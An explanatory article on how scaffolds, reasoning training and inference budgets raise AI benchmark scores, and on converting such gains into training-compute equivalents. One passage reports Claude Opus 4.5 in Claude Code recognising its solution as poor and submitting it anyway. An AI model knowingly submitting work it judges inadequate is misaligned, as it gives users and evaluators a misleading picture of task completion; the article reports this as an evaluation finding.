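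The October 2026 experiment supports part of this argument, since the trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's. But a model has to be able to make use of longer answers, so the 28 points still depend on the training. Ord expected, based on his findings, that scaling up training would bring slower progress. METR's time horizons show no slowdown since he wrote in October 2025, though they can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, better pretraining and longer thinking.

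So the label "low-compute" fits the early versions of this method better than the later ones. Even R1's reasoning training used 5% to 20% as much compute as pretraining, more than the 1% typical of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023. By 2025 the leading companies were making the method one of the main uses of their training compute. Answers also took much more compute to produce than before.

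Reasoning training can still take little compute for companies that follow others. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 0.01% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and that Nvidia's comparable stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took less than 1%. Both models got impressive scores, but both had first been trained on chains of thought generated by existing reasoning models, o3-mini for Microsoft and R1 for Nvidia.

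## How much scaffolds add to the models of 2026

Reinforcement learning taught models to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes, which AutoGPT and similar scaffolds had tried to make them do from outside the model. Models still need a scaffold to run their tool calls, but it is less clear how much the scaffold's design matters. In tests published in 2026, switching scaffolds made no detectable difference to some models and changed the scores of others by 30 percentage points or more.

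### From a plain loop to a commercial product

Suppose a bakery's ordering program charges some customers twice, and an agent has to find the bug and fix it.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is the simplest design in wide use. It keeps only the core of AutoGPT's loop, in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool (for example, to search the code for the word "payment"), and sees the result before reasoning again. In the version that *inspect_ai.agent* documents, part of the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the loop continues until the model calls a special tool to submit its answer.

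Triframe, which METR originally built for OpenAI's o1-preview, makes several calls to the model before every action. The first call suggests a strategy. Several parallel calls then each propose an action, such as reading the payment code or running the program's tests. Further calls rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out the one with the highest rating. If each proposal is sound 90% of the time and they fail independently, at least one of three proposals will be sound 99.9% of the time. But the same model writes all the proposals and ratings, so it may repeat a mistake across proposals or fail to rate the best one highest.

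Commercial coding scaffolds have a simpler loop but much more built around it. METR describes OpenAI's Codex as similar to ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also runs one main loop, but the model can start sub-agents to search the code or plan next steps. Both products have long, detailed prompts that tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each company tunes its product for its own models. Claude Code also inserts reminders into the user's messages as it runs, according to Meridian Labs' *Agent Scaffolds*.

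For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding scaffolds. Claude Code had 43 tools. Codex kept memory between sessions and controlled risky actions with fixed rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox that restricts what the agent can access. At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code, with the command line as its only tool and the full conversation as its only memory. Yet its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose, because developers reported these scores themselves, for different models at different times. Still, it suggests that most of the extra code is there more for safety, cost control and convenience than to help the model solve the task.

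### Coding agents barely notice the difference

METR tested this more carefully in February 2026, because people doubted that its simple scaffolds could show the full ability of models for which companies had built specialised ones. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. To check whether any differences were due to chance, METR resampled its data many times and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Informal tests on several other models since April 2025 had shown no major improvement either.

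The transcripts suggest that the commercial products had no advantage because their makers designed them for a user who checks in from time to time, and nobody does so during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its four-step plan, and submitted it anyway instead of starting again.

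The result doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because METR used plain GPT-5 and not GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex. METR doubted that switching models would more than double the horizon. At the recent rate of growth, horizons double in less than four months.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Vats and Golev also found that scaffolds with similar success rates used very different numbers of tokens. They ran two open models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, between scaffolds. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

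Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, whichever of the two models it used. Runs in Goose mostly failed because of bad reasoning. Runs in OpenHands failed because of poor checking or ran out of turns, and runs in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. A developer choosing among these scaffolds would see little difference in how many tasks get done, but a large difference in cost and waiting time.

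### Gaps of up to 28 points on research questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, got a different result on GAIA, the benchmark on which AutoGPT did badly. The study compared three scaffolds on five models, and Starace published the predictions before collecting the data. The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, planner–actor–rater, the model splits the question into subtasks, carries them out and reviews the progress, with a separate prompt for each role. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without any tools, and a fresh call carries it out.

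The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Level 2 questions need more steps than Level 1 questions. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models.

| Model | Gap on Level 1 | Gap on Level 2 | Planner–actor–rater minus ReAct, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | +22 |
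| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | +28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | +6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | +2 |

Opus answered 56% of the Level 2 questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with planner–actor–rater, a gap of 28 points. But the 84% excludes about a sixth of the planner–actor–rater runs, which crashed, mostly because Anthropic's service returned an error that the connecting software couldn't read. Counting those crashes as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them assumes that Opus would have done as well on those questions as on the others, which is probably generous, since questions that send the model to more web pages give it more chances to hit the error. The real gap is likely between 14 and 28 points.

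The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate itself, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Averaged over the models, ReAct needed 22 tool calls per Level 2 question, against 9 for planner–actor–rater and 6 for planner-then-executor. ReAct may have done worse than them partly because browsing is clumsy.

Comparing only the two scaffolds that shared the same tools avoids this problem, and their design still affected scores. On Level 2, Gemini scored 86% with planner-then-executor and 75% with planner–actor–rater. Planner-then-executor, which writes the whole plan first, suited Gemini but hurt Haiku, which scored 23% with it on the easier Level 1 questions, well below its scores with the other two scaffolds. So a developer can't assume that a scaffold that helps one model will help another.

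### The same model at 70% and 100%

The largest gaps are on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two scaffolds. The standard one gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted one uses the company's memory-management features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary (compaction).

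| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The figures for Gemini and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the standard score for Fable 5.2, are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other Fable score is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the scaffold. But the scores listed there for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match those models' adapted runs, so the Fable score presumably comes from an adapted run too.

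OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the first row. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play these games. It found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves nearly tripled the score and cut the number of output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score.

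Scaffolds often improve accuracy by using more inference compute, but GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapted scaffold scored higher and cost less than its best run with the standard one (about $19,000 compared with $26,000). The scaffold also mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapted scaffold with its reasoning turned off (96.7%) than in the standard one at maximum effort. With reasoning off, there was presumably little hidden reasoning to keep, so most of that gain must have come from how the adapted scaffold handled the rest of the history.

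Another company got a similar result with an Anthropic model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's scaffold, compared with its official score of 30.2%. The post promotes the company's software, but the size of the gain is consistent with ARC Prize's measurements.

### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the weaker scaffold was better in some comparisons than in others. METR's simple scaffolds gave the model the tools it needed and the results of its earlier actions. ARC Prize's standard scaffold discarded most of what the model had worked out, and Starace's ReAct loop made it operate a browser. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the same pattern. Asking a recent model to write out its steps improves its performance little, but preventing it from doing so lowers its performance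 a lot. If this explanation is right, a 30-point gap is due more to a poor scaffold lowering the score than to a clever one raising it.

Starace also ran every model with reasoning off to control costs. The two scaffolds with planning stages therefore had the models write plans that a reasoning model might have made anyway. The gaps might have been smaller with reasoning on, but nobody has repeated the comparison that way.

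How much a scaffold adds also depends on the task. A coding agent gets error messages and test results from the computer, and its unfinished work stays in the files, so it can recover even if the scaffold manages memory badly. In a puzzle game, what the model has learned about the rules exists only in its context. This would explain why both coding studies found small differences. But the gap can be large in coding too. Starace cites an earlier result by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with basic elicitation and 62% with more thorough elicitation.

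A third explanation is that models do best in the conditions they trained in. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept across actions and with long conversations summarised, so ARC Prize's standard scaffold put them in an unfamiliar situation. This explains the ARC results well but METR's less well, because Codex and Claude Code gave no advantage there even though their makers tuned them for these models. Perhaps a model needs the kind of memory it had in training but can cope with most other differences between scaffolds.

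### Scaffolds that AI writes for weaker models

If a good scaffold depends so much on the model and the task, each combination needs its own, and AI systems can now design them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were four sets of questions, 3,900 in total, about what characters in a story believe or want. Each strong model could test its scaffold on a separate sample of 195 questions with known answers, and typically did so about five times.

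On its own, GPT-5.4-mini answered 49% of the questions correctly. With scaffolds written by AI it averaged 76%, and all 57 of them raised its score. The best one, written by GPT-5.5, brought it to 91%. By comparison, the larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% unaided, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 94% with a scaffold designed by people. Even the scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score to 68%.

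The builders achieved this mostly with ordinary software engineering. Every scaffold forced answers into a format that the marking program could read, and nearly all sorted the questions by type and handled each type differently. About half contained code that computed some answers by fixed rules. Few relied on sampling several answers and taking a vote.

Therefore, not all of the gains count as elicitation. On one question set, BigToM, most answers depend on whether a character saw something change. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 50% on these two-choice questions, no better than guessing. Scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 raised its score to 100%. When a scaffold achieves this by applying a rule in code, the combined system has the ability, but the model has contributed little. On the sets where such rules didn't work well, the best AI-written scaffolds scored lower than the one designed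 by people.

The builders themselves worked inside coding scaffolds, so the experiment also gives some evidence on whether models work best in their own company's scaffold. In eight matched comparisons, results were only 1.3 points better on average with the company's own product than with Cursor, another company's product, and that difference could easily be chance. Claude Code did improve Claude Opus 4.7's results by 3 to 5 points when the model's reasoning effort was high enough.

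### Training a model to do without its scaffold

Developers could also try to make a scaffold unnecessary by training the model on records of its own scaffolded runs. Chain of thought similarly began as a prompt and became part of training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tests how far such training can replace a scaffold.

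The researchers began with tiny networks of about 680,000 parameters, trained from scratch to complete sequences of nested brackets and to solve a box-pushing puzzle. A scaffold let each network search, for example by backing up when a checking program rated a step poorly. They then trained networks of the same size to reproduce whole searches without the scaffold. These never matched the scaffolded originals, however the researchers varied the amount and mix of training data. Larger networks did. Networks of the original size also did when the scaffold was simple enough, at least on familiar kinds of problem.

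They explain this with a theorem about finding routes. In a simple example, a map has 1,000 junctions joined by one-way streets, and a model can only detect whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. A scaffold can use this model to find out whether any route leads from one junction to another. It starts at the first junction, uses the model to find which junctions can be reached directly from there, marks them, and repeats this from every marked junction. This takes at most a million trivial queries and one bit of memory per junction.

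A model without the scaffold has to answer from the whole map. A transformer can't do this for every map if its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the map's size, a limit that Gai and colleagues rely on and that Merrill and Sabharwal had also found. A chain that short adds nothing that extra width couldn't. For example, ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 different chains, and a wide enough network could check them all at once. The proof again depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture.

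The theorem's limit disappears when the chain of thought can be long enough, so the theorem doesn't imply that models will always need scaffolds. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens could in principle carry out the search itself. In another experiment by Gai and colleagues, on arithmetic with 20 operations, a small network that wrote out nearly every step did as well without a scaffold as with one.

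They also tried a real language model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The scaffold had the model write many solutions, then combine them in groups until one remained. With 85 calls per problem, accuracy rose from about 31% to 43.6%. The same model, trained to write out the whole process in one answer, levelled off near 36%. A version with 4 billion parameters, trained the same way, overtook the scaffolded smaller model, although the larger model presumably started from a higher score.

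All these students learned by imitating finished transcripts. Reinforcement learning on their own attempts taught reasoning models to check their work. That may be a better way to absorb a scaffold, but the experiments didn't test it.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. This held within Anthropic's family on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for the smallest model to 3 for the largest. Qian and colleagues found the same tendency when five builders wrote scaffolds for two models. GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points on average, while the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 11. The scaffolds slightly lowered Gemini's scores on two sets of questions that it already handled well. Gai and colleagues tested a small model that other researchers had trained specifically for mathematical proofs.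 They found no clear gain from a scaffold that used up to seven calls, and a clear gain only from a much larger one.

This shrinkage is partly because a model that already gets most answers right has less room to improve. The AI-written scaffolds removed about 51% of the errors GPT-5.4-mini made on its own and about 46% of Gemini's. But almost all of Gemini's improvement came from BigToM, the set on which it too had scored no better than guessing.

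The gains haven't shrunk on harder tasks. The gap on Level 2 of GAIA was as large for Opus as for Haiku. On ARC-AGI-3, the adapted scaffold added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and 37 for the much stronger GPT-6 Astra in September. It added 30 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the most it could have added, since that brought the model to 100%.

A given scaffold probably adds less as models learn to do its job themselves, while harder or longer tasks create a need for new scaffolds. Better models can also quickly make up for a bad scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly twice what GPT-5.6 Sol had scored four months earlier with its memory intact, even though Astra used the standard scaffold that had badly hurt Sol's performance.

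## Expressing the gains as training compute

A planning scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on GAIA by up to 28 percentage points, and chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 39. These numbers don't show which improvement was larger, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how quickly ordinary progress raises scores on them. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique.

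### Four steps and one example

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score p without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model of the same kind would reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first, so that CEG = C′/C.

All the models should be compute-optimal, meaning that their developers split the training compute between parameters and training data in the way that gives the best performance.

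Results from Google's PaLM models give an estimate for chain-of-thought prompting. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. Google trained every size of PaLM on the same 780 billion tokens, so the ratio of training compute between two sizes is the ratio of their parameter counts. With the standard prompt, the 62-billion-parameter model solved 9.6% of GSM8K problems and the 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9%. With chain-of-thought prompting, the smaller model solved 29.9%. The prompt therefore improved the smaller model's score more than scaling to 540 billion parameters did, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by at least 540/62, or about 9.

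It is hard to say how far the prompt's gain exceeds that of a ninefold increase in training compute, because Google had no larger PaLM to test. The ninefold increase added 8.3 points and the prompt added 20.3. If every further ninefold increase also added 8.3 points, matching the prompt's gain would take about 200 times the compute. But two models are a weak basis for extrapolation, and Davidson and colleagues kept the figure of 9.

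The result also depends on the size of the starting model. The chain-of-thought prompt didn't help PaLM with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, so at that size there was no gain to convert. The gain can also be defined as the training compute that the prompt saves. With the prompt, a PaLM model somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters would presumably have matched the 17.9% that the largest model scored without it, using between 9 and 67 times less training compute. Davidson and colleagues consider this second definition equally valid, and point out that the two can give different results when a technique's gain changes with scale.

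### The estimates

These are some of the gains Davidson and colleagues calculated from other researchers' results. The table gives the one-time compute for each technique as a share of pretraining compute, and its last column compares the inference compute per answer with and without the technique.

| Technique | Test | CEG | One-time cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | GSM8K and several others | over 9 | none | 10 times |
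| Toolformer (a calculator, a search engine and three other tools) | Facts, arithmetic and dates | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT (browsing, learned by imitation) | Answers to questions from Reddit | over 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | GSM8K | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Verifier trained on steps, compared with one trained on final answers | MATH | about 8 | 0.001% | unchanged |
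| LATS (an agent that searches over attempts) | HumanEval programming exercises | over 10 | none | 80 times |
| InstructGPT | Following instructions | over 3,900 | 0.31% | unchanged |

Several entries need correcting or qualifying. LATS probably costs about 168 times as much to run as a plain answer, a figure its developers confirmed to the forecasters Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. WebGPT's inference cost can't be unchanged, because the system calls the model again for each of up to 100 browser commands. WebGPT's figure of 13 comes from a comparison in which using eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than growing the model from 13 to 175 billion parameters, so it doesn't measure the value of having a browser.

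The figure for InstructGPT is the least reliable. In the main text, Davidson and colleagues multiply a gain of 30 from supervised fine-tuning by a gain of 130 from reinforcement learning to get 3,900, but in a footnote to the same sentence they multiply 4 by 130 to get 520. The larger product implies that a GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters would have done no better than InstructGPT with 1.3 billion, and nobody has trained such a model to check. They also call the result overly optimistic, because the test measured what people preferred, which is what the training had maximised. They put the gain above 130 on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks.

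### Where the measure fails

A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that a technique is very good or that extra training compute barely raises scores on that test. The gain is infinite if scores don't rise with model size at all, and it can be very large if they rise only slightly. For example, WebGPT had a gain of over 220 on TruthfulQA when a reward model chose among several answers, but the original GPT-3 models hardly became more truthful and informative as they grew, so almost any improvement would have looked like an enormous increase in compute.

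If larger models score lower than smaller ones, the formula can turn an improvement into a loss. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, using Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. One of the eight tests was AQuA, a set of algebra problems published by Ling and colleagues in 2017. Without the prompt, the larger model did worse on AQuA than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards and a better score corresponded to a smaller model. The formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would mean that adding the prompt was equivalent to removing 95% of the training compute. Davidson and colleagues call this value meaningless and note that the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

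On the other seven tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2, far below PaLM's 9. One reason is that most of these tests covered knowledge and common sense, where written steps add little. The other is that Google had trained the largest PaLM inefficiently. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases, and a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM with 62 billion parameters had almost 13 tokens per parameter, and the largest PaLM had only 1.4. By that rule, the largest model's training compute would have been better used to train a model with about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. Such a model would probably have beaten 17.9% with the standard prompt. If it had also beaten 29.9%, the true gain would be below 9, so even the "lower bound" for chain-of-thought prompting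 may be too high.

Other estimates depend on extrapolation. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, LATS scored 71 and the simpler ReAct agent scored 32, both running GPT-3.5. Davidson and colleagues converted this 39-point difference into compute by extrapolating a line through the scores of two models. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and they assumed that it had taken ten times as much compute to train. The gain is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. The same method would give about 90 if the difference between the two models had been 20 points, and about 8,000 if it had been 10. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so the factor of ten is a guess. Davidson and colleagues describe the estimate as very uncertain and left it out of their summary table.

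Google made Minerva by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific papers, and Minerva chose its answers by majority vote. The same kind of line, fitted to PaLM's scores, showed that Minerva's gain on the MATH benchmark was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1.2 million. On GSM8K, the gain was equivalent to multiplying it by 6.

Many agents do tasks that a language model without tools can't do, such as browsing a website or running a program, however much compute its developer uses to train it. No C′ exists for these tasks. Lifland and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would probably be very hard for even a future GPT-6 to beat GPT-4 at tasks on the internet if only GPT-4 had internet access. LATS has a figure for HumanEval because a model without tools can also write short programs.

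Published results are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to test a technique where it works well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it favours their technique. Davidson and colleagues don't have much confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together show gains like those from a 10-fold to 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. That range seems fair for the tests in their survey, but their second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting suggests it is too high for a typical task.

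### Adding the gains together

Lifland and colleagues tried to use these estimates to forecast how much more capable an open or stolen model might become after its release, as people found new ways to use it. They did this work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models.

They first adjusted each gain to a hypothetical average task. Chain-of-thought prompting went down to about 3, a compromise between PaLM's result and the later ones. WebGPT's tools got 8, because they seemed to be worth about 20 on question answering and much less elsewhere. For each new technique, they then guessed how much it would add to earlier ones of the same type. Finally, they ranked the five types from the largest gain (G₀) to the smallest (G₄) and combined them with a discount:

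total = G₀ × G₁^0.6 × G₂^0.36 × G₃^0.216 × G₄^0.13

Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before. This discount accounts for overlap between techniques. For example, a model that already checks its work gains less from an external verifier. By late 2023 their estimates were 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. Multiplying these gives about 860 million, while the formula gives about 46,000. They considered values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible in place of 0.6, which gives totals from about 1,200 to 2.4 million.

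Lifland and colleagues' central trend was a tenfold gain each year, with a range of 4-fold to 40-fold depending on the constant. Taken literally, this would mean post-training techniques had contributed more than the growth of frontier training compute, which is about fivefold a year. They told readers not to take the number too seriously and concluded that the measure has "serious flaws", especially over long periods. They recommended experiments that combine techniques on a fixed model and report the scores directly. They found surprisingly little published evidence on how well techniques combine, and some of it didn't match their expectations. For example, they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, but on HotpotQA using both was much better than using either alone.

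### About tenfold for the first reasoning models

In August 2025 Epoch AI applied the measure to reasoning models, using more data than the two-point estimates. It collected the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve to them, since scores level off near 0% and 100%. It then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the score of a reasoning model such as o1. It divided that amount by the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point.

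On GPQA Diamond's science questions, o1's gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 9. Across this test and two mathematics tests, the estimated multipliers ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Anthropic's models gave a similar result, assuming Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original models.

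Claude 3.7 Sonnet could also run without extended thinking, which let Epoch AI separate the gain from training from the gain from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is roughly threefold from each. The separation is imperfect because, even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

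A sigmoid is more realistic than a straight line, but near the top of the scale it turns a small error in the score into a large error in the estimated gain. Lifland and colleagues fitted one to HumanEval scores. On that curve, going from 50% to 55% takes about 1.5 times as much training compute, while going from 90% to 95% takes about 4.4 times as much. Epoch AI also notes that its curve ignores other improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the estimate too low, and that if the estimate implies a very large training run, that run might be impossible because there isn't enough text to train on.

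Reasoning helped on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, but about 10% showed essentially no improvement, including a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks consist mostly of questions with checkable answers, so the tenfold figure is good evidence of a large advance on those questions but much weaker evidence about other work.

### When the larger model becomes cheaper

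The compute-equivalent gain does not include the compute used to run the model. Chain-of-thought prompting takes about ten times as much compute per answer, and the extra compute adds up with every use, so a ninefold gain does not mean a ninefold saving in total compute.

Suppose a developer has a model with N = 70 billion parameters, trained on D = 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training took C = 6ND, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a direct answer of 20 tokens takes c = 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP, ignoring the compute used to read the question. With written reasoning, the answer is 200 tokens long and takes 10c.

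The alternative is to train a better model with 9C and let it answer directly. If parameters and data both grow with the square root of compute, this model has three times as many parameters and each direct answer costs 3c. The total compute for training and n answers is

smaller model with written reasoning: C + 10cn

larger model answering directly: 9C + 3cn

The totals are equal when 7cn = 8C, so n = 8C/7c, which is about 240 billion answers. Below that number, the smaller model with written reasoning uses less total compute. After 240 billion answers, it would have generated about 48 trillion tokens, or 34 times as many as it was trained on. At 100 billion tokens a day, OpenAI's rate when Epoch AI compared the company's training and inference spending, generating that many would take about 16 months.

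Training the larger model would not be worthwhile for someone who needs only a thousand answers. Generating them with the smaller model would use less than a hundred-millionth of the extra compute needed to train the larger one.

The break-even point depends on how the developer uses the extra training compute. If the developer only adds parameters, as Google did with PaLM, each direct answer from the larger model takes 9c and the break-even point rises to about 1.7 trillion answers. If the developer only adds data, each direct answer takes the same compute as one from the smaller model and the break-even point falls to about 190 billion, although a model trained that way might not improve as much.

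Developers have been moving in the second direction. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the size of new models, relative to the compute-optimal size, has been falling by about 42% a year. Smaller models trained on more data are cheaper to use and suit techniques that make many attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes the compute for these attempts in the choice of model size. Inference takes 2Nk FLOP per token served, where N is the number of parameters and k is the number of attempts, so halving N allows twice as many attempts with the same compute.

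All these calculations assume that the two models give equally good answers. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) tested this on mathematics problems by comparing a model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters but the same amount of training data. The smaller model could spend the difference in total compute on extra inference, by revising its answers or searching with a verifier. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by

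M + 3(M − 1) × (pretraining tokens / inference tokens)

When users generate few tokens, most of the larger model's extra compute goes to training, so the smaller model can use much more inference compute before its total matches the larger model's. It could use about 258 times its normal inference compute per answer if there were 0.16 inference tokens for every pretraining token, but only about 16 times if there were 22. The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems or when usage was low, while the larger one was often better on the hardest problems or when usage was high. There is no break-even point for a problem that the smaller model can't solve at any practical output length.

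In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord cites work suggesting that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. PaLM's ninefold gain for tenfold longer answers is near the top of that range, while the verifier and LATS are less efficient if we take their lower bounds at face value. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. This is a 14-fold difference, although the article describes it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold.

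### Capability as a curve

The scores used to calculate a compute-equivalent gain also depend on how many tokens the evaluator lets the model use. This hardly mattered for the direct answers of 2022, because a model that has given its answer can't use more tokens. But agents can keep working for millions of tokens, so evaluators have to set a limit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested the effect of that limit on computer-security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after their budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released since November 2025 gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. An average run at the 50-million limit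 cost about $10, which a determined attacker could easily afford, but an evaluator has to pay for several runs of many tasks.

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, calculated how the token limit affects time horizons. It measured horizons at an 80% success rate, whereas METR's usual figures use 50%. For the best models, the horizon on narrow security tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The larger budget therefore lengthened the horizons by a factor of six or seven, more than the difference between the models at either budget.

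Progress also looked faster with the larger budget. The trend among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper. The institute had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper than that would mean doubling about every 3 months.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. One of the institute's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens would see a success rate of zero for every model and scaffold, and might conclude that none of the techniques helped.

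More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores also levelled off eventually on every benchmark examined, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

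The exchange rate between training and inference compute can therefore change with the inference budget as well as the task. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss-120b with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, the same ratio as in the PaLM example. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, so its lead widened as both models wrote more. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more from each token. If an evaluator compared the smaller model using a new scaffold with the larger model, the scaffold might appear to be worth more or less than a ninefold increase in training compute, depending on how many tokens the evaluator let both models write.

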